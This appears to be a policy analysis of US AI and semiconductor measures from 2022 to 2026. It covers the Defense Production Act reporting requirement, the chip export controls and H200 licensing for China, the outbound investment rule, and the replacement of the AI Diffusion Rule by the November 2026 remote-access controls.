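In February 2026, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, open its technology to unrestricted military use. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that defense officials had warned they might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy expert at Vanderbilt University, told AP that the government had never used the law to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Biden had used the Act to ask AI developers only for information.

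Commerce used export-control law rather than the Defense Production Act when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Interest in compulsory disclosure continued outside government. DiMolfetta's (2026) *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* reported in October on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies reveal how they use AI to build new models. In Congress, proposals for renewing the Act included a subcommittee to assess how AI and other technologies affect defence supply chains, according to the legislative tracking service Legis1.

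### The dispute over using a defence law for AI

The main legal objection was that Biden had used a defence law to pursue a much wider agenda. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that concerns about "societal harms", discrimination and lost jobs had driven Order 14110, while the authority for its reporting rules came from a Cold War law. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

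Part of the answer is that Congress itself did much to expand the Defense Production Act. In testimony to Congress, Levin (2025) listed a broader definition of national defence among the changes to the Act over the years. BIS also argued directly that defence suppliers already used AI.

Even if AI firms belong to the defence industrial base, section 705 may not cover everything BIS wanted to ask. BIS says most of its surveys collect facts about employment, supply chains, finances and production. A one-off survey of who can train large models, and with what equipment, is similar to those, but a permanent quarterly reporting duty that includes tests of whether a model can copy itself is less so. BIS replied that AI was changing fast enough to need "an ongoing assessment", and Alan Estevez, who ran the agency, presented the rule as a continuation of its long record of surveying defence industries.

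No court appears to have decided whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting requirement. The government's case was strongest on the security of model weights and the danger of weapons. It was weakest where officials described the reports as a safety check for the public, as Buchanan did, and a company challenging the rule could have quoted him.

Opponents also said that the requirement would hold back innovation. In March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI" and argued that Biden's demands could scare off would-be innovators. BIS estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, a trivial cost for companies able to afford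 such training runs. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, but Commerce could raise the thresholds.

Trade secrets were a more serious concern. Training plans and details of how a company protects its weights are valuable to competitors and spies, and BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive". It responded that section 705 forbids the government to publish what companies submit. However, the president may release the information if he decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A ban on publication also does little to stop hackers. BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store the data, which suggests it had not settled the matter.

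Finally, Congress had never voted on reporting by AI developers. It had renewed the Act itself at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, and defenders could argue that it could have narrowed the survey power, just as it let four of the Act's original seven titles expire in 1953, including the powers to seize property and control prices. But renewing a general law is weak evidence that lawmakers wanted this use of it, especially since most of the renewals came before anyone had built a frontier model. Boak noted that the Biden administration was also considering legislation, and a statute would have settled the objection.

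### Why it fell on the first day

The requirement was part of Order 14110 and ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal the order, which they called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. The platform did not mention the reporting requirement, and Trump gave no AI-specific reason for the revocation. The record therefore shows hostility to the order as a whole, but not whether Trump or his advisers had considered the reports separately.

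The reporting rule had to be final before the revocation to survive it. In the 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration, BIS issued the far more complicated AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule. But BIS had chosen the usual process of proposal and comment for the reporting rule, and it is much less clear that a reporting duty for American companies would have qualified for the military and foreign affairs exemption.

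A finished rule would still have been vulnerable, because BIS would have issued it under Order 14110. It would have come under the section 5 review, and Trump's officials could have stopped enforcing it while they worked to repeal it. Finishing the rule would probably have changed how the requirement ended, and perhaps when.

The reporting requirement concerned what American companies were building at home. Export controls and the outbound investment rule, which Trump left in place that day, also restrict American companies, but they limit what reaches China or other foreign buyers. Trump's officials could easily describe a domestic reporting duty as red tape, and the foreign threat in BIS's argument was less direct.

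None of this explains why the reports did not return. Officials could have asked frontier developers the questions BIS had drafted in 2024, but apparently chose not to. The government had the Defense Production Act's survey power for most of 2025 and 2026, BIS was planning surveys of other industries, and the Pentagon was willing to threaten an AI developer with the same Act.

The loss of the reporting requirement is evidence against the idea that a security rationale protected a measure, but only if security was the real reason for the reports. Readers who find Buchanan's explanation more convincing than BIS's will classify the requirement as a safety measure, and its loss is then consistent with that idea.

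## How far did the chip controls on China survive?

The reporting requirement ended with Order 14110, but the export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment had never depended on that order. At the end of 2026 a company still needed a licence to sell China advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or the fast memory they use. The Trump administration kept the licence requirement but changed its policy on when to grant licences more than once.

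### How the controls of 2022 to 2024 work

The first of the Biden rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It added high-performance chips, computers containing them and advanced chip-making tools to BIS's list of goods, software and technology that exporters may need permission to send abroad. BIS wrote that China was using such computing power to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

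Each control also has a review policy, which tells officials how to treat licence applications. For most applications in 2022, BIS chose a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS reviewed applications case by case if the tools were going to factories in China that belong to American or allied companies.

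Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has most of its chips made in Taiwan, where ordinary American export controls would not reach them. BIS covered them with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in plants that depend on them. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore needs an American licence. BIS also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

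The 2022 rule also let BIS inform a single company that it needed a licence for a specific export, which was faster than publishing a general rule first. Exporters call a written notice of this kind an is-informed letter.

In 2022 BIS decided which chips to control partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, but the limit was easy to design around. Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 and H100 chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

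The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the old chip test with a simpler one based on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores about 16,000. Designers can slow a chip's links with little loss of performance on some tasks, but lowering its TPP makes it a weaker processor. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, which makes it harder to get round the limit by joining many small chips.

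In the 2023 rule, BIS also applied the presumption of denial to companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted the chips delivered, and required licences for exports to more countries through which chips might reach China.

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of parts and machines that China would need to build its own AI chips. These included high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Some experts regard access to this memory as the main obstacle to Chinese production of advanced AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. The restrictions also covered equipment for advanced packaging, which joins chips into one unit, and tools that can make both old and new generations of chip. BIS also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need licences for goods others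 can buy freely.

The controls on chipmaking tools depend on allies, because companies in the Netherlands and Japan make some of the most important machines. The Biden administration negotiated with both governments to align their controls, and the American rules exempt shipments from countries that apply equivalent restrictions.

### What stayed in the regulations

On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump took office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a correction to the list entry for advanced chips, fixing a mistake in the foundry due diligence rule (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Such corrections are routine, but this one shows that the new administration was maintaining the control.

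On 8 June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability*, a section of the government's online edition of federal regulations, still required licences to send China advanced chips, listed chip-making tools and high-bandwidth memory. Officials were still to presume denial of applications for the memory, unless the buyer had its headquarters outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, in which case they were to presume approval. The section also contained the worldwide chip licence requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not being enforced.

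The new administration tightened some controls. It added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March 2025 and another 23 that September. It also decided that the standing permission that let the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their factories in China would end on 31 December 2025.

Lawmakers wanted tighter controls on chipmaking tools. In February 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, led a bipartisan letter warning that gaps in the controls threatened national security, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). On 2 April, a Democratic senator, a Republican senator and a Republican representative introduced a bill to tighten the controls and bring the Netherlands and Japan into line with them, according to FDD's *Congress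 Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

### The H20, from licence demand to revenue share

After the 2023 rule restricted the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fall just below the published limits, so at first it could sell the chip without a licence. The H20 is an H100 with fewer processing cores, but it keeps fast memory, which suits it to running trained models.

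In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. This was stricter than any Biden-era restriction on the H20, and it fitted the security rationale for the controls well. The restriction lasted about four months. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, in August 2025 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

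BIS also told chip design software companies that they needed licences to export to China, then lifted the requirement in July 2025 after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. It reportedly held back other measures against China during tariff talks. Some former officials objected that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue and trade concessions, whereas earlier administrations had refused Beijing's requests to negotiate over such decisions.

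BIS did not have to amend the published chip thresholds to require a licence for the H20 or to grant one. The licence requirement determines which sales need permission and the review policy sets the starting point for a decision, but officials make the decision. An administration can therefore leave the requirement and the policy unchanged and still allow many sales or almost none, so the survival of a rule is limited evidence of how many chips are sold to China.

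Individual licensing decisions are also hard to track. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2023 rule that the law requires it, with limited exceptions, to keep licensing information confidential, so outsiders learn about licences mainly from companies' earnings reports, officials' testimony and the press.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

The H200 is a more powerful version of the H100, and under the Biden rules BIS would normally have refused to license it for China. On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, a publisher of law firm commentary, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it there if the government received a 25% fee. This time BIS changed the published rule.

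The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those limits cover the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips already on sale in the United States. An exporter must meet several conditions to qualify:

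- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- The computing power of a given chip model shipped to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since that model's launch.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and such users must not get remote access to them.
- A Chinese cloud company must not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
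- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The cap counts sales since launch, so it allows more exports of an older product with a long sales record than of a new one. If American customers had bought a million chips of one model, the exporter could send up to half a million to China.

The conditions on military use are harder to enforce than the cap. In 2022, BIS justified broad controls partly on the grounds that China's policy of joining civilian and military industry "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". The 2026 rule relies on exporters and Chinese buyers to make that distinction. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that BIS has also had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

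The laboratory tests made it possible to charge the 25% fee on the chips. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and direct shipments from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and on 14 January Trump placed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for most domestic uses.

This arrangement has legal weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control statute forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications. The government can reply that it is taxing imports, that a manufacturer could avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, and that some chips for domestic use might also be taxed. But if the chips enter the country only to satisfy the export rule, a court might see the tariff as a charge for the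 licence. The sellers are unlikely to seek a ruling, because they could lose their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they sought its records rather than an end to the sales.

The export control statute let BIS relax its controls on H200 sales to China without prior public comment. BIS called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)". The earlier refusal to allow those sales also had a security rationale.

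The controls are graded "kept" for December 2025, when Trump had announced the H200 sales but the published rules were nearly unchanged. They are graded "altered" for December 2026. All other applications for advanced chips still faced a presumption of denial, and the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

### How many chips reached China

The new policy had little practical effect in the first half of 2026. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that Washington was licensing a broader group of buyers but that deliveries were still negligible. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress the same month that shipments had been minimal.

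The main obstacle to H200 sales was China's import restrictions, which were meant to encourage companies to buy domestic processors. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first deliveries arrived in August under import licences that China granted case by case. American licences reportedly allowed each approved buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

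Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that Nvidia gave no separate figure for the H200.

The revenue also does not show how many chips Chinese companies could use on the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Even if all ten buyers had received 10,000 each, the total would be only a sixth of the number held there.

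On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast. The company had just lost Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied hardest for sales to China, and on 16 November BIS had issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Huang's loss, the new rule and Beijing's restrictions could each have contributed to the decision, but the January rule remained in place.

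### The case for sales and the case against them

The administration argues that Chinese AI companies will get chips from somewhere. In its view, buying from Nvidia keeps them dependent on American hardware, because they write their software for it, and helps fund American research. Blocking those sales would give Huawei and other Chinese suppliers more customers and help them improve faster. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the January rule, Kessler said that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had made a similar argument about Chinese competitors.

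CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls made limited progress in holding back Chinese AI and chip development but clearly accelerated Beijing's push for self-reliance. That push began before Biden's rules. In 2014 China adopted a national plan to build a leading chip industry by 2030, and it has tended to restrict foreign suppliers as its own companies catch up.

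Critics think the sales help a military rival. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April 2026 that giving China cutting-edge AI chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race". Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported that he also wanted Congress to close loopholes and act against smuggling. McGuire's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Protecting the Foundation*, called controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools one of the most powerful instruments the United States has in its technological competition with China. On this view, Chinese developers' greatest shortage is computing power, and every H200 eases it while Chinese factories still cannot.

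Much depends on whether buying American chips would make China dependent on them, and Beijing's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the administration's view that it would. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was already saying China was "rejecting" the H200 when the January rule came out. A government that rations American chips can use them to fill gaps and keep the rest of the market for its own suppliers. China would then get much of the benefit critics fear while developing little of the dependence Kessler and Huang hoped for.

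Because the same rationing left so few H200s on the mainland, the 2026 sales probably did less for Chinese AI than smuggling and remote access, though neither is easy to measure. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* described research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, Chinese developers were using chips much more powerful than the H200 despite the licence requirement, and the dispute over licensing policy covered only part of what China could obtain.

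A House bill, H.R. 6875, would bar BIS from granting most licences for certain chips to China unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving each one. Without such a statute, a president can tighten or loosen the review policy with a single rule, as Trump did.

### The outbound investment rule

The outbound investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, supplements the chip export controls by restricting American investment in Chinese technology companies. Biden ordered it in August 2023, in Executive Order 14105, because investors can bring a company management advice, contacts and credibility as well as money. The Treasury's rule bans Americans from certain deals with Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, and requires them to notify the department of others. For AI, the restrictions depend partly on how much computation was used to train a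 model. The rule bans investment in developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and generally requires notification of deals involving models above 10²³.

Trump left Biden's order in force, but in a February 2025 memorandum on investment policy he put it under review and raised the possibility of extending it to fields such as biotechnology and hypersonic weapons.

The annual defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 gave the restrictions a firmer legal basis by writing an outbound investment programme into statute. It extended the programme to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and to countries including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations, and Biden's rule continues to apply in the meantime.

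The rule is graded "kept" for both dates. Before the statute passed, it rested on a national emergency that the president must renew every year, so a later president could have ended it by letting the emergency expire. Ending the programme altogether would now take an act of Congress.

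## Why was the AI Diffusion Rule dropped, and what replaced it?

Despite the chip controls on China, Chinese companies could still get American computing power in other countries, for example by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or renting them in foreign data centres. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to close these routes with the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. The Trump administration never enforced it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule and, in the same document, imposed controls that cover fewer countries but are stricter about renting chips to Chinese companies.

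### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. From then on they would have needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip, or a computer containing one, to any country. A chip counted as advanced if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high performance density. BIS then eased the requirement for some countries and not for others, which produced three tiers:

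- The top tier was the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive chips without a licence after signing a certificate about how they would use them.
- The middle tier was most of the world. BIS gave each country a default allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027 and would license sales up to that limit.
- The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS left its existing rules for them unchanged.

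Buyers in the middle tier had two ways to avoid the national cap. Orders far too small to train a frontier model needed only a notice to BIS, and data centre operators could apply for authorised status, which let them buy much more in return for security measures. BIS had created that status in October 2024 so that approved data centres could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many licences. The host government had to promise that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The Diffusion Rule split the scheme into a universal authorisation and a national one. Basic security duties for authorised operators were due to start in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

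The certificate for top-tier buyers also required them to promise not to give companies from outside the top tier enough remote computing power to train one of the most advanced closed models, unless BIS agreed.

BIS also created a classification, 4E091, for the private weights of those models. This was the first American export control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send them abroad, with exceptions for trusted companies that met security conditions. BIS exempted weights that anyone can download and put no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface. A company in Brazil could therefore have kept using an American model hosted in the United States, but the developer would have needed permission to store a copy in São Paulo.

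### The security argument for a worldwide rule

BIS had justified its earlier chip controls by the danger of even small numbers of advanced chips reaching China's military, but in the Diffusion Rule it was concerned with large clusters. It reasoned that if companies built enough of them around the world, frontier models would end up in places where China could steal the weights or divert the chips. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It considered weights a greater risk than chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

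BIS therefore had to explain why exports to friendly countries needed licences. It answered that some risk of theft remains even when the buyer is a trusted company in an allied country, and that a worldwide requirement would show officials where the chips went. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the rule itself, in which BIS made only "minimal changes" for the 18 trusted places. The second is stronger, because smugglers who lose their base in one country can move to another, and officials who require licences only for listed countries will learn of the move late.

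BIS accepted that the controls could do harm. It wrote that foreign companies needed large quantities of chips for the world to benefit from AI, and that American developers might need to build clusters abroad to keep their lead. The export control statute requires the agency to protect that lead, so harm to American companies was a security concern from the start.

### Why the Trump administration dropped it

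On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with partner countries. The companies and countries had already complained, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The complaints had substance. Nearly every foreign sale of an advanced chip would have required a licence, a certificate or a notice. The top tier included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, so Poland and Portugal would have faced limits that Germany and Spain did not, although all four belong to the same single market.

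Neither objection contradicted the claim that China was getting chips through third countries, and BIS promised a replacement. Trump's advisers had probably seen the proposal early. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cites news reports in which Biden officials said they had consulted the incoming team. That team may not have agreed with the rule, but the consultation makes it less likely that the new administration dropped it simply because it was unfamiliar.

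### Eighteen months on the books

BIS could have withdrawn this interim final rule quickly, but it chose to keep the text in the regulations until a replacement was ready. Exporters could ignore the new worldwide requirement but were less sure about passages where BIS had restated older guidance. BIS later had to clarify that some earlier chip controls still applied (National Law Review, 2026).

The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March. A rule did not appear until November, when BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to credit other departments with its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the phrase as a sign that officials disagreed about issuing the rule,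 which may also explain the March withdrawal.

A scandal probably affected the timing of the new rule, which BIS released days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid reports about his ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of those chips may have gone on to China. But the rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have drafted much of it earlier. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share with industry as soon as September.

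The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the old one. The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights are therefore graded "lapsed" for December 2025 and "rescinded" for December 2026. BIS had restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but by a letter to the company rather than through the 4E091 classification.

### Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies

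The November rule mainly concerns remote access, in which a customer rents computing power without possessing the chip. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI computing power this way.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips these customers can use. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit works out as:

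12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

TechCrunch reported the same number, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk it was about 800 H100s or 200 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. He called that a meaningful number but said frontier models need thousands of chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

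Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, even long after the sale, it needs a licence for the change of use. Operators already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, which should help some online retailers and social media companies.

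Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the operator will not say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. The duty also covers those customers' own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that an exporter may need a licence if, for example, the data centre's customer is a Singaporean company training models for a Chinese one.

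The new rule's legal basis is less secure than that of ordinary chip controls. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to extend its authority to cloud access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS can argue that it is licensing the chips and attaching conditions to their use, which export law has long allowed. That argument is strongest when an exporter knows at the time of sale what the chips will be used for, and weaker when a foreign operator that already owns the chips takes on a new customer.

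BIS also claimed that an older control had always covered some of this business. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply chips "for" a company headquartered in China. In November BIS wrote that this requirement covers any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it told violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims contestable. If BIS is right, some past deals were illegal when the companies made them.

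### Five more countries and the Emirates

The new rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most places to pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped, how much and to whom. The change brings the number of countries where buyers need a licence to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

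McGuire says the four Asian countries were among the eight largest importers of AI chips, with imports far out of proportion to their economies. He thinks the licences will help but expects smugglers to move to other countries, perhaps Nepal or Bhutan. BIS can add countries to the list, but it would first have to detect the shift.

The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms than Malaysia, where licence applications carry no presumption of approval or denial. Exporters need a licence for most shipments to the UAE, but BIS presumes approval, and they need none if BIS has already approved everyone involved. Holland & Knight lists these terms among the new requirements, while Legal 500's article presents them as preserving the favourable treatment that BIS granted the country in July 2026.

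### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS issued the foundry rule a day after it published the Diffusion Rule, and the two are easy to confuse. The foundry rule applies to companies such as Taiwan's TSMC that make chips for other firms, and to the companies that package and test those chips. To stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips under false descriptions, BIS presumed that an advanced logic chip was a data centre chip, subject to export licensing, unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. BIS (2026) lists three ways to do that, which involve BIS-approved designers, BIS-approved packaging companies, and "authorised" designers that meet set criteria.

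McGuire told ChinaTalk that the requirement had not been in effect, for "various arcane regulatory reasons", and that Commerce had not enforced it. One likely reason is that it depended on the Diffusion Rule. The presumption only determined how to classify a chip. Whether a shipment then needed a licence depended on its destination, and for most destinations the need for a licence came from the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which BIS had stopped enforcing.

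BIS fixed this in November 2026 by requiring a licence, whatever the destination, when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. It also removed two of the ways manufacturers could overcome the presumption for designers in China, the other restricted countries or the five newly listed ones. McGuire gives the example of Xiaomi, a Chinese company that would now need a licence to have TSMC make an advanced phone chip. The change also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

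The foundry rule is graded "kept" for December 2025 and "altered" for December 2026. The 2025 grade is doubtful. BIS corrected the rule in February 2025 and was still explaining the approval process in April 2026, which suggests the rule was in operation. But if McGuire is right that nobody enforced it, the 2025 grade should be "lapsed".

### Is it a second Diffusion Rule?

Legal 500's article calls the November rule "AI Diffusion" 2.0 in its title, but a comparison of the main clauses only partly supports that label.

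| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | About 45 countries, and any foreign data centre that serves embargoed customers above the limit |
| Country tiers | Three | None |
| National caps | Yes, for 2025 to 2027 | None |
| Small orders | Notice to BIS only | No licence in most countries; the old exception is gone |
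| Authorised data centres | Universal and national schemes | Both removed; an older general scheme for approved buyers remains |
| Closed model weights | Licence required | Control removed |
| Renting chips | Top-tier buyers promise not to rent out enough to train a frontier model | Licence above 12 million TPP for embargoed customers, whatever the use |
| American companies abroad | Exempt in top-tier countries | Exempt in the five new countries; not exempt from the data centre control |
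| Foreign-made chips | Rules reach them worldwide | Retained |

Both rules responded to officials' fear that China was getting American computing power through third countries, and both applied controls in allied countries to stop it. The new rule relies on BIS having kept the Diffusion Rule clause that extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to every destination. That clause lets BIS control a Taiwanese-made chip in a Norwegian data centre, for example. BIS also kept an exception for shipments connected with manufacturing advanced chips.

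However, Biden's officials wanted to control where in the world anyone could build a large cluster, whereas under the new rule BIS mostly considers who will use it. For example, a local company in a middle-tier country outside the list of 45 can now buy 100,000 H100s for domestic customers without a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, its order would have counted against a national cap unless BIS had authorised the data centre. Conversely, a Norwegian data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company exceeds the new limit, because the chips total 16 million TPP. The old certificate would have allowed this, since 1,000 H100s are probably too few to train a frontier model.

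WilmerHale notes that the old exception for small orders allowed more than twice the new threshold of 12 million TPP, and it expects more companies to exceed the new threshold. It may be right, but the old limit applied to sales to buyers outside the embargoed countries, while the new one applies to computing power for companies from those countries.

The November rule is therefore better described as a stricter version of the controls on China, with parts of the Diffusion Rule's machinery attached. It does not require much the same thing of much the same people, so "remade" is not added to the old rule's grade. Despite the reasons it gave for dropping the Diffusion Rule, the administration has again burdened business and partner countries by requiring data centre operators in every allied country to answer questions about their customers. It has not so far revived the attempt to ration chips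 among countries that had done nothing wrong.

The new rule could also be short-lived. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes Trump as saying on the day of its release that "selling the other chips is a good thing", meaning chips below the most advanced. Julian Gewirtz, another former Biden official, told ChinaTalk that the president seemed "pretty unaware" of the rule just before a trip to China, where his hosts would want it withdrawn. Because it is an interim final rule, it would be as easy to withdraw as the last one.

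### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, a year before the Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration tried to address rented computing power by proposing that American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs. When BIS corrected its China chip export controls that April, it still did not say whether it would restrict cloud access for developing large models, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

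Commerce does not appear to have finished or formally withdrawn the cloud proposal, although its legal basis outlasted Order 14110. The proposal is graded "lapsed" for both dates.

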